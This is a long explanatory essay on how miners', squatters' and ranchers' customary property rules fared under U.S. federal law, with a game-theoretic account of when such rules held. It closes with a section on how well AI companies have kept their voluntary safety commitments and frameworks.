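Congress turned much of the miners' system into federal law. It gave squatters the first chance to buy their farms, but on stricter terms than the claims clubs had set. It made it illegal for ranchers to claim the sole use of public grass. Scholars have offered several explanations, but most fit one or two of these outcomes better than all three.

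### How miners' customs became law

Before the gold rush, the federal government tried to earn money from minerals. From 1824 to 1846, it ran a leasing system for lead mines in Illinois, Iowa and Wisconsin, which Clay and Wright describe in Cole and Ostrom's book. Miners had to take their ore to licensed smelters, which owed the government a 10 percent royalty. The system worked fairly well at first, but in the 1830s many smelters stopped paying. Some government agents helped them, and also sold valuable mineral land at the price of farmland.

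After 1849 Congress considered licenses, auctions and leases for the California goldfields. But it had failed to collect royalties in Illinois and had even less hope of collecting them 3,000 miles away. Members from the new western states also opposed any measure that would take money out of the region.

California moved faster, with a state law of 1851 under which local customs "shall govern the decision" in disputes over mining claims unless they conflict with other state law. The California Supreme Court quoted it in *Morton v. Solambo Copper Mining Co.* (1864). In *Harvey v. Ryan* (1872), a trial judge had refused to hear testimony about an unwritten custom because the district had written rules, but the state supreme court said the law did not distinguish between written rules and unwritten customs. Courts also held that a miners' rule was valid only while miners generally obeyed it,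 and let juries decide whether miners did. A rule could therefore lapse without a vote to repeal it. California still had the 1851 provision in January 2026, in nearly the same words, according to FindLaw's *California Code, Code of Civil Procedure*.

Congress followed in July 1866 with a law granting a right of way to ditch and canal owners. The law also declared mineral land "free and open to exploration and occupation", subject to the miners' local rules. A miner who had held a lode under those rules and had spent at least $1,000 on labor and improvements could buy it for $5 an acre. The law also protected water rights acquired by local custom. In 1870 *An Act to amend "An Act granting the Right of Way"* let miners buy placer claims, which cover loose deposits such as gold-bearing gravel, for $2.50 an acre.

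Congress passed the main statute, *An Act to promote the Development of the mining Resources*, in May 1872. *History of Public Land Law Development* notes in its chapter *Legal Aspects of Mineral Resources Exploitation* that the statute did not simply codify the two earlier acts. It differed even more from the rules of the first camps.

| Subject | Early California codes | Federal acts |
|---|---|---|
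| Who could hold a claim | 8 of 52 codes restricted foreigners | Only citizens and people who had declared that they would become citizens |
| Size of a placer claim | 10 to 15 feet square in the first codes | Up to 160 acres from 1870, and 20 acres per person from 1872 |
| Work requirement | Regular work in season, such as one day in three | $100 of labor or improvements a year from 1872 |
| Number of claims | Limited in 47 of 52 codes | One per person on each lode in 1866, no limit in 1872 |
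| Extra ground for a discoverer | 10 of 52 codes | Included in 1866, dropped in 1872 |
| Disputes | Often a camp jury or arbitrators | The ordinary courts |
| Permanent title | None | Available by purchase |

Congress kept the camps' basic method. A miner still got a claim by finding minerals and marking the ground, and if he failed to do the year's work, someone else could take the claim. Districts could still make their own rules about marking, recording and the amount of work, as long as those rules met the federal minimum.

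The equality of the early camps did not last. A 20-acre placer claim could hold nearly 3,900 claims of 15 feet square. At the $6 a day that hired men earned during the gold rush, a miner could do $100 worth of labor in 17 days. Once he bought the land, he no longer had to work it. Congress was only partly responsible for this change. By the 1850s many camps had already enlarged their claims and let miners buy as many as they liked, so the 1872 act was closer to those later customs than to the rules of 1849.

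### What the Preemption Act gave settlers

Squatters had also won some legal support before Congress acted. In 1839, Iowa's territorial legislature made contracts to sell improvements on public land enforceable, so a settler who sold his claim could sue a buyer who did not pay.

Congress was less generous. In September 1841 it passed the Preemption Act, which let a citizen, or an immigrant who had declared that he would become one, buy up to 160 acres at the minimum price if he lived on the land, improved it and built a house there. Widows and other heads of families qualified too. If two people had settled on the same quarter section, the right to buy it belonged to whoever had settled first. The land officers decided such disputes, and each officer received 50 cents from every applicant.

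These terms protected a family farm but ruled out much of what the clubs did. The Johnson County club in Iowa had let a member claim 480 acres, and the Fort Dodge club later allowed 320. The act excluded anyone who already owned 320 acres and anyone who left his own land to settle on public land in the same state. A settler had to swear he did not intend to resell the land for profit. If he lied, he lost the land and the money he had paid for it. Any transfer of his right before he received title was void.

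The act also left gaps that a club could fill. It covered only land the government had already surveyed. And it did not delay the auctions, so a settler lost his protection if he could not raise $200 for his quarter section before the sale began.

Preemption passed as part of a bargain. Eastern states feared that cheap western land would draw away their workers, according to Infoplease's *Preemption Act*. The act therefore promised to share the proceeds of land sales among all the states, after giving an extra 10 percent to nine of them in the West and South. Most Democrats voted against it, although preemption was one of the goals they cared about most. The sharing of proceeds ended in 1842, but preemption survived.

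### Why ranchers got permits instead of land

The ranchers asked for far more land. In 1878 the explorer John Wesley Powell recommended pasture homesteads of 2,560 acres, and a federal commission proposed the same size in 1880. Congress acted on neither proposal. By Libecap's figure of at least 25 acres per cow, even a homestead that size would have fed only about 100 cattle. Between 1904 and 1916 Congress did create larger homesteads in parts of the West, but it limited them to 640 acres, enough for about 25 cattle.

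In February 1885 Congress rejected the range right itself. *An act to prevent unlawful occupancy of the public lands* banned fences around public land unless the builder had a good-faith claim to title. It also banned "the assertion of a right to the exclusive use and occupancy" of that land. This made a newspaper notice like Charles Johnson's, which claimed a whole Montana valley as his stock range, unlawful even if he never built a fence.

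Any citizen could report a fence in a sworn statement, and the federal district attorney then had to sue. If the court found the fence illegal, the owner had five days to remove it. Anyone who used threats to keep settlers off public land risked a fine of up to $1,000 and a year in prison.

That August President Grover Cleveland ordered the fences down, writing in *Proclamation 271* that the public domain should be kept for "actual settlers in good faith". Fourteen months later the head of the General Land Office reported on 375 illegal enclosures containing 6.41 million acres, according to *History of Public Land Law Development*. They averaged about 17,000 acres each, more than a hundred times the size of a homestead.

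Some states and territories were friendlier to the ranchers. Wyoming's Maverick Law gave their association control of the roundup. In 1883 Idaho made it a crime to graze sheep on a range that cattle had already occupied, which turned a cattlemen's custom into law. A sheepherder convicted under this law argued before the U.S. Supreme Court that it conflicted with the 1885 act, but he lost in 1918. The Idaho law only kept out sheep, though, and a homesteader with a federal claim could still settle in the middle of the range.

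Without fences or title, a rancher could discourage newcomers only by leaving them no grass. Libecap quotes a complaint that a stockman had to "keep his range eaten to the ground". *Bureaucratic Opposition to the Assignment of Property Rights* (Libecap 1981) cites a study of southwestern ranches from the 1920s that shows the damage. On public land the calving rate was 34 percent and 15 percent of the cattle died, compared with 50 percent and 7 percent on private land. Some of this gap may exist because people had bought the best land first.

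Congress finally regulated grazing on the public domain in June 1934. *Leasing the Public Range* attributes the change partly to growing conflict among livestock owners and partly to public concern about overgrazing. Under the *Taylor Act* (1934), the secretary of the interior could create grazing districts and issue permits lasting up to ten years for an annual fee. The secretary also decided how many animals each rancher could graze.

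Settlers and stock raisers who already had land or water nearby got priority for the permits. To that extent, Congress accepted the old custom that a range belonged to whoever was already using it. But land or water acquired in 1934 did not count during the first year, presumably to prevent a last-minute rush. A permit was also only a license, because under the section titled *Grazing permits*, permits do not create a right in land.

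### Which explanation fits all three?

The government may have adopted whatever rules made the land most productive. Mining fits this explanation well. A company that might wait years for a return on a deep mine needs to know it will still own the mine, and Libecap credits the mining acts with providing that security.

Grazing does not fit this pattern. Congress kept supporting small farms in dry country long after they had begun to fail. In eastern Montana, the drought of 1917 to 1921 took a typical homestead from earning $2,225 a year to losing $114. In three counties there, the number of farms fell by 43 percent between 1916 and 1930, as the remaining farmers bought their neighbors' land and doubled the size of their farms.

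Squatters are a harder case. *The Distributive Politics of Squatters' Rights* argues that an efficient government would have protected its auctions, since they bring in revenue and give land to the person who values it most. By that standard, preemption failed. But the highest bidder isn't always that person, because a family that has cleared a farm may value it more than anyone else and still be unable to borrow enough to outbid a speculator.

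The number of voters who stood to benefit explains Congress's choices better than efficiency does. Squatters had strong support in Congress before the bargain of 1841. In 1840 the Senate voted 26 to 9 to extend a temporary preemption law, and the House agreed by 121 to 64. Many more Americans hoped to own a farm than a cattle ranch, and members of Congress saw little to gain from giving ranchers grants 16 times the size of a homestead. But miners were a tiny share of the country's voters, and they got their minerals almost free. If Congress had only counted voters, it might have charged miners a royalty and spent the money in the East.

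Libecap's 1981 paper argues that the Departments of the Interior and Agriculture both had an interest in opposing the ranchers' claims, and that the departments' rivalry over who would run the range probably delayed controls until 1934. One possible reason for opposing the claims is that an office that handles homestead claims has more work, and can ask for a larger budget, when the land goes to many small farmers instead of a few large ranchers.

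Libecap tried to test this theory with budget figures. In one calculation, budgets rose with the number of claims but not clearly with the acreage. The relationship disappeared when he accounted for the size of the whole federal budget, and he concluded that the question needed more work. The theory fits the later delay better than the original refusal, because Congress ignored the proposals of 1878 and 1880 a quarter of a century before the Department of Agriculture had a Forest Service. By 1848 the government had closed the offices that managed minerals, so few officials had a stake in resisting the miners. That may have helped the miners, but it doesn't explain why Congress later gave them title.

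In Murtazashvili's theory of distributive politics, property law changes mainly through fights over who gets the wealth, and being first on the land helps because the first arrivals are usually the best organized. Squatters organized into clubs and miners into districts, and both groups won. The cattlemen had also arrived before the homesteaders and were much better organized, but they lost. Murtazashvili could reply that the homesteaders must have been stronger politically. That may be true, but if we judge a group's strength by whether it won, we can't use the theory to predict who will win.

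Morriss (2005), in *Hayek & Cowboys*, argues more generally that state law crowds out custom. A government can pay for courts and police with taxes, including taxes collected elsewhere in the country, while a miners' court depends on what its members will contribute. Once a region becomes wealthy, people also want government power so they can take a share of the wealth. Morriss suggests something is lost in the change. In 1860 four systems of courts operated around Denver, three of them without official standing, and the journalist J. H. Beadle wrote that there was less crime then than in the two years after regular government arrived. This is weak evidence, because Beadle gave no figures and, as Morriss acknowledges, was trying to sell a book.

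Crowding out helps explain why ordinary courts replaced camp juries, but it explains much less about which rules those courts would enforce. The miners' districts lost most of their power, but many of their rules survived in the 1872 act. In Wyoming the ranchers themselves used government to take a larger share. By Morriss's own account, they lost because homesteaders had a legal right to settle on the range.

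Competition for the resource seems to explain the three outcomes best. Libecap points out that miners had almost no competition for their land, because they usually arrived before farmers and the ground was seldom fit for crops. Congress could accept their rules without taking anything from another group of voters. The Native people whose land it was could not vote. Squatters competed with outside buyers and with eastern states that wanted the revenue, and Congress could win over the states with money. Ranchers competed with homesteaders, for whom Congress had written the land laws, and Congress could not give both groups the same land and water.

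Two other cases support this explanation. Ranchers in Texas needed as much grass as those farther north, but the seller there was the state, which wanted cash and let ranchers buy their ranges. Western states also adopted the miners' and farmers' custom that the first person to divert water from a stream had the best right to it. Libecap notes that the people in each area who wanted this rule had similar interests, and that it passed into law smoothly.

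Mistaken beliefs also played a part. Many people thought plowing the plains would bring more rain and ranchers were keeping families off good farmland. Congress might have treated the ranchers better if it had known how little rain to expect.

### What became hard to undo

Libecap argues that a property rule is hard to change once people have invested in reliance on it, even after its faults are obvious. The free mining policy of 1866 is one example. According to *History of Public Land Law Development*, it continued except where Congress closed land to mining or required leases for particular minerals, such as oil and gas. The U.S. Code (2016) still described other valuable minerals on federal land as "free and open to exploration and purchase".

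Under the 1872 act a miner could buy a 20-acre placer claim for $50, plus costs, and owed the government no royalty on what he dug up. Clay and Wright connect these generous terms to the growth of the world's leading mining industry. This does not prove that a royalty would have prevented the growth, since the government never managed to collect one in the goldfields. But each mine opened on these terms added to the number of people who would lose if Congress changed them.

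Rejecting the ranchers' claims also had lasting effects. Farms on the Great Plains took more than 60 years to grow to a workable size. Much of the range never became private property, and in 2006 the Bureau of Land Management still managed about 177 million acres of it.

When Congress adopted the miners' rules, it also adopted their omissions. The 1866 act made anyone who damaged a settler's land while building a ditch pay for the harm, but neither it nor the 1872 act dealt with the gravel that hydraulic mines were washing onto farms downstream.

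## When did customary rules hold, and when did they fail?

Miners made their own rules for about seventeen years before Congress first passed a law for the goldfields in 1866. The Fort Dodge claims club broke up after two years. The Johnson County club in Iowa lasted only four, but it disbanded because its members had bought their farms, so a short life doesn't always mean failure. A better test is whether most people under a rule obeyed it for as long as they needed it.

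### Why keep a rule when there are no police?

In a simple model, miners choose each week whether to keep a rule against stealing from one another's claims. A miner who steals while everyone else keeps the rule gets the most that week, T (for temptation). If they all keep the rule, each gets a smaller reward, R. If they all steal, each gets even less, P, because they lose time guarding their ground. A miner who keeps the rule while others steal from him gets the least.

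If the miners will never meet again, each does best to steal. If they expect to spend more weeks together, the others may stop cooperating with a miner who steals today. How much that matters to him depends on d, the weight he gives to next week compared with this one. A d of 0.8 means that a dollar next week is worth 80 cents to him now, perhaps because he is impatient or because there is a one-in-five chance that the group will have broken up by then.

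Suppose that after one theft everybody steals from then on. A miner who keeps the rule gets R every round, which adds up to R/(1 − d). A thief gets T once and P in every later round, which adds up to T + dP/(1 − d). Keeping the rule pays at least as well if

d ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

The top of the fraction is what the thief gains this week. The bottom is that gain plus R − P, the amount he loses in each later week.

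If T is 5, R is 3 and P is 1, then d must be at least 0.5. At exactly 0.5, both choices are worth 6, because 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + ... and 5 + 0.5 + 0.25 + ... both add up to 6. If the only reason to discount the future is that the group may break up, the miners must expect at least two rounds together on average, counting the present one.

If a thief can steal for k rounds before anyone notices, he collects T in each of them, and d to the power k must reach the level that d alone had to reach before. With a delay of three rounds, d must be about 0.79, because 0.79 cubed is roughly 0.5. A bigger prize also raises the required d. If T is 12 instead of 5, d must be about 0.82 even when the others notice at once. With both the three-round delay and the bigger prize, d must be about 0.94, so the miners would have to expect more than fifteen rounds together.

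A high enough d makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom, in a chapter of Ingram and Hong's *Property Rights and Land Policies* (2009), notes that the theory of repeated games allows anything from no cooperation to full cooperation. A miner who expects everyone else to steal does best by stealing too, however patient he is. But in single-round experiments, where game theory predicts that nobody will contribute to a common fund, people gave on average 40 to 60 percent of the amount that would have been best for the group.

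Punishment also takes no effort in the game, because the other players just stop keeping the rule. On the frontier, somebody had to stop work and confront the offender. As Ostrom points out, everyone benefits from enforcement whether or not they help with it. A group that has agreed on a rule therefore still has to persuade its members to enforce it.

### Six conditions that helped

Rules were easier to keep when other people could see a breach. A tool left in a hole showed that the ground was taken, so a man who jumped the claim could not plead ignorance. Ostrom describes a Peruvian community where farmers irrigate their fields in a fixed order. Those waiting watch their neighbors finish, so it is hard for anyone to take more than his share. Wyoming's cattlemen had no such check on the size of one another's herds, and they badly overstocked the range.

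It also helps if many people see the breach at once. Duffy and Xie (2015) randomly sorted a fixed population into new, anonymous groups in every round of a game, and people cooperated significantly more when the groups were large. In the model behind the experiment, anyone who meets a cheat stops cooperating, so the refusal to cooperate should spread faster and hurt the cheat more when a breach has more witnesses. The Johnson County club had this advantage at its auction, where the members stood together around the platform.

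The gain from breaking the rule also had to be small. A miner who seized his neighbor's claim got a small patch of ground that was probably poor. In *Gold Rushes Are All the Same* (2012), McDowell reports a similar explanation from Benin, where the anthropologist Tilo Grätz thought that miners dropped disputes partly because they could move to another shaft. Disputes over river diversions, where far more money was at stake, ended in court.

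Even a severe penalty can fail to deter people when the prize is large, as the army in California found. According to Umbeck, a soldier earned $7 a month, and the punishment for desertion ranged from years of hard labor to death. The number of soldiers still fell from about 1,059 in April 1847 to about 660 in 1848. The army discharged some at the end of the war, but many others deserted to look for gold.

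Umbeck's argument that people agree on property rights as land becomes more valuable can be consistent with this condition, even though valuable land also attracts more thieves. If T, R and P all become ten times larger, the required d is still 0.5, because it depends on the size of the prize relative to what a man earns by obeying. On rich ground, small claims kept a thief's gain close to what he could dig from his own claim.

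The rules also held only when members needed one another. A cattleman who defied his association could lose his place in the roundup, and without it he could hardly collect his herd. In the game, exclusion lowers his payoff after a breach. If he loses 3 each round instead of earning 1, d needs to be only 0.25.

Miners depended on their neighbors much less. Morriss notes that a miner could leave a district, and that whole groups seceded and formed new ones. He argues that easy exit keeps rules tolerable, since the people a rule hurts will go elsewhere. That is an advantage, but it also makes expulsion a weak threat. The mining camps must have relied more on the fact that anyone who took another man's claim gained little and risked a fight with him.

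For the rules to hold, newcomers also had to accept them, and they had little reason to if the rules gave them nothing. If a late arrival can earn only 1.5 by obeying, because the good ground is taken, he will keep the rule only if d is at least 0.88. In California, newcomers could vote and could take over any claim that its holder had stopped working.

McDowell describes Brazilian gold diggings with and without such a share. When miners found gold on private land, the law entitled the owner to 10 percent of what they dug. Owners usually took only 5 percent, to attract more miners, and the miners let them assign the claims as long as there was room for everyone. Other landowners hired gunmen to keep independent miners out. The anthropologist David Cleary called these closed diggings "the most violent and unstable" of all.

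Legal title did not solve the problem either. In 1988 the Indonesian government used soldiers and police to clear independent miners off company land, but they came back. By 2001, 68,000 of them were on company land, and the government no longer wanted to confront so many voters. One company, Aurora Gold, gave up and took a $42 million loss.

News of cheating may also spread less easily in a fast-growing group. *Why the West Became Wild* (2017) models a community in which people learn about cheating through their acquaintances. Someone with few connections can cheat with less risk, so rapid growth, high turnover and separate settlements of newcomers all weaken cooperation. The group may then exclude people with few connections.

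The paper uses this model to explain why cooperation declined in mining towns as their populations surged, and why residents turned on some nonwhite settlers but not others. The first explanation is consistent with Stewart's finding that cooperation was harder in large camps. The second calls for more caution, because Americans also gained land by driving out miners who had broken no rule.

However, the legal scholar Michael Madison (2024, in *Knowledge Commons Past, Present, and Future*) argues that social norms can govern large, diverse groups, and cites Wikipedia and the Linux operating system as successful cases of shared governance.

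Customary rules also failed when a rival authority offered a better deal. Federal law offered homesteaders in Wyoming full title to land that the ranchers' rules would have denied them, and the preemption law made a similar offer to two families at Fort Dodge. In the game, the outside offer replaces P, the payoff a person gets after breaking with the group. If the offer is worth 2.5, a person has reason to keep the rule only if d, the weight he puts on the next round, is at least 0.8. If the offer is worth 3, the same as keeping the rule, even a very patient person has no reason to stay loyal.

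A rival authority makes a group harder to govern even before anyone leaves. Ostrom observes that groups without official recognition often need nearly everyone's agreement to change a rule, because an outvoted member can appeal to the government.

The group does not need full ownership, however. Edella Schlager, who worked with Ostrom, studied fisheries close to shore and found that fishers could organize if they had the right to enter, catch fish and manage how others fished. They did better still if they could also keep outsiders out. The right to sell mattered less. This matches the frontier, where miners managed without title but ranchers could not survive without a right to exclude homesteaders.

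Finally, members had to expect the group to last. *Ghost Towns and Big Cities* (Dunn and Siodla, 2026) finds that many of the western towns that grew up near mines eventually died, largely because of their poor locations. But neighbors on small claims dealt with each other every day. If they expected a camp to last another hundred days on average, the chance of meeting again the next day was about 99 percent. A river company that worked for a year or more before it saw any gold could expect far fewer rounds.

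The claims clubs held even though members knew roughly when their club would end. In theory, everyone should cheat in the last round, when no one can punish them later. Expecting this, they should also cheat in the round before, and so on back to the first. The clubs avoided this because the reward came at the end. A member needed his neighbors most on the day of the auction, and he could lose his farm if he had cheated them earlier. A group therefore needs to last only until its members have received what they joined for.

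### How this compares with Ostrom's principles

Ostrom reached a similar list by studying fisheries, forests and irrigation systems that local users had managed for generations. She found no specific rules that the successful groups shared, so she looked for more general features that the successes had and the failures lacked. In 1990 she published eight of these as "design principles".

Six of the principles apply fairly directly to the frontier:

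- It is clear who may use the resource and where its boundaries lie.
- Most of the people a rule affects can take part in changing it.
- The people who watch for breaches are users themselves or answer to the users.
- Penalties start small and become heavier for serious or repeated offenses.
- Members can settle disputes quickly, cheaply and close to home.
- Outside authorities let the group make its own rules.

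Several of these match conditions on the frontier. Clear boundaries and local monitors make breaches easier to see, a vote gives newcomers a reason to accept the rules, and when the government leaves the group alone, members cannot turn to it for better terms.

In the simple game, everyone agrees on whether a player broke the rule, and a single breach ends cooperation forever. The principles on disputes and penalties matter because real people make mistakes and disagree about what a rule means. California miners took such disagreements to arbitrators, and the Johnson County club had elected judges. Without them, one misunderstanding about a boundary could have started a feud.

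Ostrom saw a good example of a small penalty in Nepal. If a farmer ignored a warning about the irrigation system's rules, three members could take one of his cows and pen it in the middle of the village. The village council gave away the milk until he paid a modest fee, and every neighbor knew whose cow it was. Frontier groups had few penalties this mild. A miner who left his claim idle too long could lose all of it, and the club at Fort Dodge followed a warning with tar and feathers. Many members then quit.

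None of Ostrom's principles deals with how much someone can gain by breaking a rule. This may be because a farmer who takes too much water usually gains only part of a season's crop, whereas a miner might make a fortune from one hole. The frontier cases suggest that temptation should be added to the list, at least where a single breach can make someone rich.

The evidence for Ostrom's principles is fairly good. Michael Cox coded 33 papers in which other scholars had tested them. By his count, 24 supported the principles at least moderately, four were neutral, and five went against them. Ostrom doubted that any list could be both necessary and sufficient for success, and warned against using hers as a blueprint.

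The Ostrom Workshop's *Ostrom Design Principles* describes institutions that last across generations and help sustain a resource, but miners wanted rules for using up the gold. Madison says that nearly all of Ostrom's research concerns things that people share and can use up, such as fish and pasture. He thinks it is a mistake simply to extend its conclusions to knowledge, which people can share without using it up.

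### The cases side by side

The table applies the six conditions to the main frontier cases. The entries are judgments, and some could reasonably be different.

| Case | Breaches visible | Modest prize | Members need one another | Newcomers accept the rules | No better offer from outside | Expected to last | Did the rules hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small gold claims, 1849–1852 | Yes | Yes | Partly | Mostly | Yes | Briefly | Mostly |
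| River mining, 1850s | Unclear | No | Partly | Unclear | Unclear | Yes | No, much litigation |
| Johnson County club, 1839–1843 | Yes | Partly | Yes | Mostly | Mostly | Until the sale | Yes |
| Fort Dodge club, 1854–1856 | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | No | Until the sale | No |
| Wyoming cattlemen among themselves, to 1885 | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Mostly, but not for herd size |
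| Wyoming cattlemen and homesteaders, 1885–1892 | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | No |

"Mostly" is generous for the small gold claims, given the chronic insecurity that Clay and Wright found there.

River companies expected to work together for years but ended up in court, while men on small claims usually kept the peace in camps that might be empty by winter. This suggests that high stakes can weaken customary rules more than the prospect of soon parting ways. The two Iowa clubs had similar rules, and differed most in whether newcomers accepted those rules and whether the law offered newcomers a better option.

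Six cases are too few to show which conditions matter most, since even six yes-or-no conditions can combine in 64 ways. In both cases where newcomers rejected the rules, they also had a better offer from the government. That offer may well be why they refused, but no case shows what they would have done without it. Anyone who fills in such a table also knows how each story ended, and may call a prize large because people fought over it.

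The cases are not fully independent either. Miners carried California's rules to Idaho and Montana, so success in a later camp may show only that people had copied a familiar system. The similar claims in Brazil and Benin arose independently, but McDowell cautions that the anthropologists who studied modern gold rushes were not mainly studying property rights.

The surviving records favor groups that organized. Clay and Wright found fewer than a third of the mining codes, and the registers of only three Iowa claims clubs survive. A camp that never agreed on rules would have left no code, so we cannot tell from the surviving codes how many camps failed in this way.

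Some of those missing camps may have been violent. The Aix-Marseille School of Economics cites research that found significantly less crime in western mining areas where state institutions were present. This is a reason not to judge every camp by the well-documented ones. It doesn't prove that customary rules failed to keep the peace, because the places that got courts and sheriffs early may have differed in other ways.

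The possible causes of failure also arrived together, which makes their effects hard to separate. *Gold Rush Legacy* (Clay and Wright, 2012) shows that California's gold production and its number of miners both peaked in 1852. By then the easy gold was running out, miners were turning to larger projects, and the state had told its courts to apply local customs. If cooperation became harder after that, the cause could have been crowding, poorer ground or the chance to sue. Within a few years, Wyoming's ranchers faced falling cattle prices, a disastrous winter and growing numbers of homesteaders.

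Researchers can learn more by comparing similar places that have different rules. Ostrom describes a study of two forests in the same ecological zone of Nepal, whose users had similar incomes and ways of life. The users of one forest took over its management in 1992 and wrote their own rules, and the forest grew back considerably. The other forest remained under a government office, its users had no way to express their views on the rules, and its condition was getting worse. The comparison can't isolate a single cause, because the forests also differed in how people punished offenders and settled disputes.

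The nearest equivalent on the frontier is the case of Montana and Wyoming, where ranchers worked under the same federal land laws but differed in political power. Wyoming's conflict with settlers was worse, but power may not have been the only reason, because the two places also differed in their mix of ranchers and farmers.

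## What have AI companies promised, and what have they kept?

Historians can check what a claims club's members did by comparing the club's register with county land records. Nobody keeps a comparable record for AI companies, whose public safety promises date mostly from 2023. Most of the evidence about those promises comes from documents the companies chose to publish.

AI companies have kept some of their promises and done little about others. Several leading developers have rewritten their pause commitments, which were the most demanding.

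### What companies promised governments

In July 2023 the Biden administration announced that seven companies had accepted eight voluntary commitments on AI. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes the text, which was only three pages long.

The companies promised to look for dangerous abilities by attacking their own models, a practice called red-teaming, and to share what they learned about risks with governments and one another. They also promised to reward outsiders who reported flaws and to protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who steals them can run the model. The other four commitments were to mark AI-made images and sound, report publicly on what their models could do, study risks to society,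 and use AI on problems such as cancer and climate change. The companies said they would follow them all until regulations on the same subjects took effect.

The July commitments covered only models more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 and every other model then available. In September the White House extended them to any model more powerful than the signing company's own best model. Without that change, a company that stayed behind the leaders could have signed without having to do anything.

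No one had the job of checking whether the companies kept their commitments. Reporters O'Brien and Miller noted at the time that some commitments called for outside oversight but did not say who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

In May 2024 sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Nine of them had already signed the White House commitments. The others included Mistral of France, Samsung and Naver of South Korea, and Zhipu of China. All sixteen agreed to publish a safety framework.

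Anyone can check whether a company has published a framework. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that helped to invent such policies, lists twelve frameworks that companies had published by December 2025. Ten came from the original signers. IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute had none on the list, nineteen months after they signed.

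### What the safety frameworks contain

Most of these frameworks are based on if-then rules. For example, if a model could help someone with an ordinary science degree make a biological weapon, the company must strengthen its protections against misuse and theft before proceeding. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first framework in September 2023. OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within months.

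The frameworks differed most on when a company would stop. By METR's count, nine of the twelve included conditions for halting a release, and eight for halting development. Only six had both: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42, a company in Abu Dhabi. All twelve provided for updates to the policy, so a company could change a rule it disliked.

The companies also do most of the checking. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, the chief executive and a senior official called the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether the safeguards were good enough. An outside reviewer was to check about once a year whether the company had followed its main procedures, but not whether the results were safe. Laws in a few places now require large developers to publish safety frameworks, but the developers still write the frameworks themselves.

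### How companies scored on the White House commitments

Wang and colleagues broke the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each taken from the original wording. A company earned a point if its own publications showed it had done what the indicator required. The researchers accepted blog posts, technical reports, policies and similar documents available by December 31, 2024, but ignored press reports and leaks. Two of them independently scored all 16 companies on every indicator. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores and settled the rest in discussion with their coauthors.

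| Signed | Score of each company, in percent | Average |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | OpenAI 83, Anthropic 80, Google 77, Microsoft 73, Amazon 67, Meta 67, Inflection 37 | 69 |
| September 2023 | IBM 53, Nvidia 50, Salesforce 50, Palantir 47, Cohere 43, Scale AI 40, Adobe 37, Stability AI 37 | 45 |
| July 2024 | Apple 13 | 13 |

The average for all 16 companies was 53 percent. (In one passage the researchers give Palantir and Scale AI 37 percent each, but the figures in the table come from their detailed scores and fit their averages.)

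Early signers scored higher, and Wang and colleagues suggest that their ordinary business practices already fit the commitments better. Inflection was an exception, signing in the first group but scoring below the average of the second. The other six early signers had the six highest scores, and all belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for leading developers. Being a large developer of advanced models therefore seems to have mattered more than signing early.

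Some companies earned a point for sharing information about risks because they were Forum members. But one point is worth only about 3 percent, so it explains little of the gap between members, which averaged 74 percent, and other companies, which averaged 41 percent.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 23 percent by the detailed scores, and ten of them published nothing that earned a point there. They averaged 34 percent on rewarding outsiders for reporting flaws and 35 percent on red-teaming. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that their red-teaming covered every kind of risk named in the commitments. They were also the only two with agreements to share private information with the US government.

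The highest average, 92 percent, was for marking AI-made images and sound. Many companies earned these points by default because they did not make models that produce images or sound. The eight that did averaged 84 percent, still higher than for any other commitment. All 16 companies reported what their models could do. This promise is easy to keep because the reports also advertise the product.

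A low score doesn't prove that a company broke its word. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything, and a company may have good reasons not to describe how it protects its model weights. Some commitments also made little sense for companies that mostly use other people's models.

A point can prove just as little. Meta earned one for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organizations, although encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some exploitation. The commitment did not define protecting children, so Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step.

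The scores also do not show that the commitments changed what companies did. A company that already ran a bug bounty in 2022 could earn the same point as one that started one because of the pledge. The average of 53 percent is best understood as the share of promised actions that companies had publicly documented by the end of 2024.

### The 2026 safety index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades AI companies' safety practices about twice a year. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, seven outside reviewers graded nine companies using 37 indicators. They considered evidence up to June 3, including the companies' answers to a survey. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades and kept the individual ones confidential.

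| Company | Overall grade | Score (A = 4.0) | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | Yes |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | D- | 0.88 | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | No |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | No |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | No |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | No |

The institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally if their models came close to a danger threshold. Some had made the promise depend on what competitors did. The reviewers complained of a "moving goalpost" and thought the changes had undermined safety frameworks throughout the industry.

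These four companies also had the four highest grades. A company can weaken a promise only if it has made one, and the institute found no published framework from Z.ai, Alibaba or DeepSeek. It urged Mistral to publish a full one. Z.ai and Mistral had promised frameworks in Seoul two years earlier.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risks, and that several of the reviewers share its concerns. The institute's chair, Max Tegmark, described the companies as "sprinting toward a cliff" when the index came out. One of the 37 indicators is whether a company endorsed a 2025 public statement about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. A panel that worried less about such AI would probably have given higher grades.

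The four companies that did not answer the survey also received the four lowest scores. Taking part was one of the indicators, and reviewers had less to credit when a company did not answer. However, companies with weak safety programs may be less willing to answer questions about them, so it is hard to know how much not answering lowered their scores.

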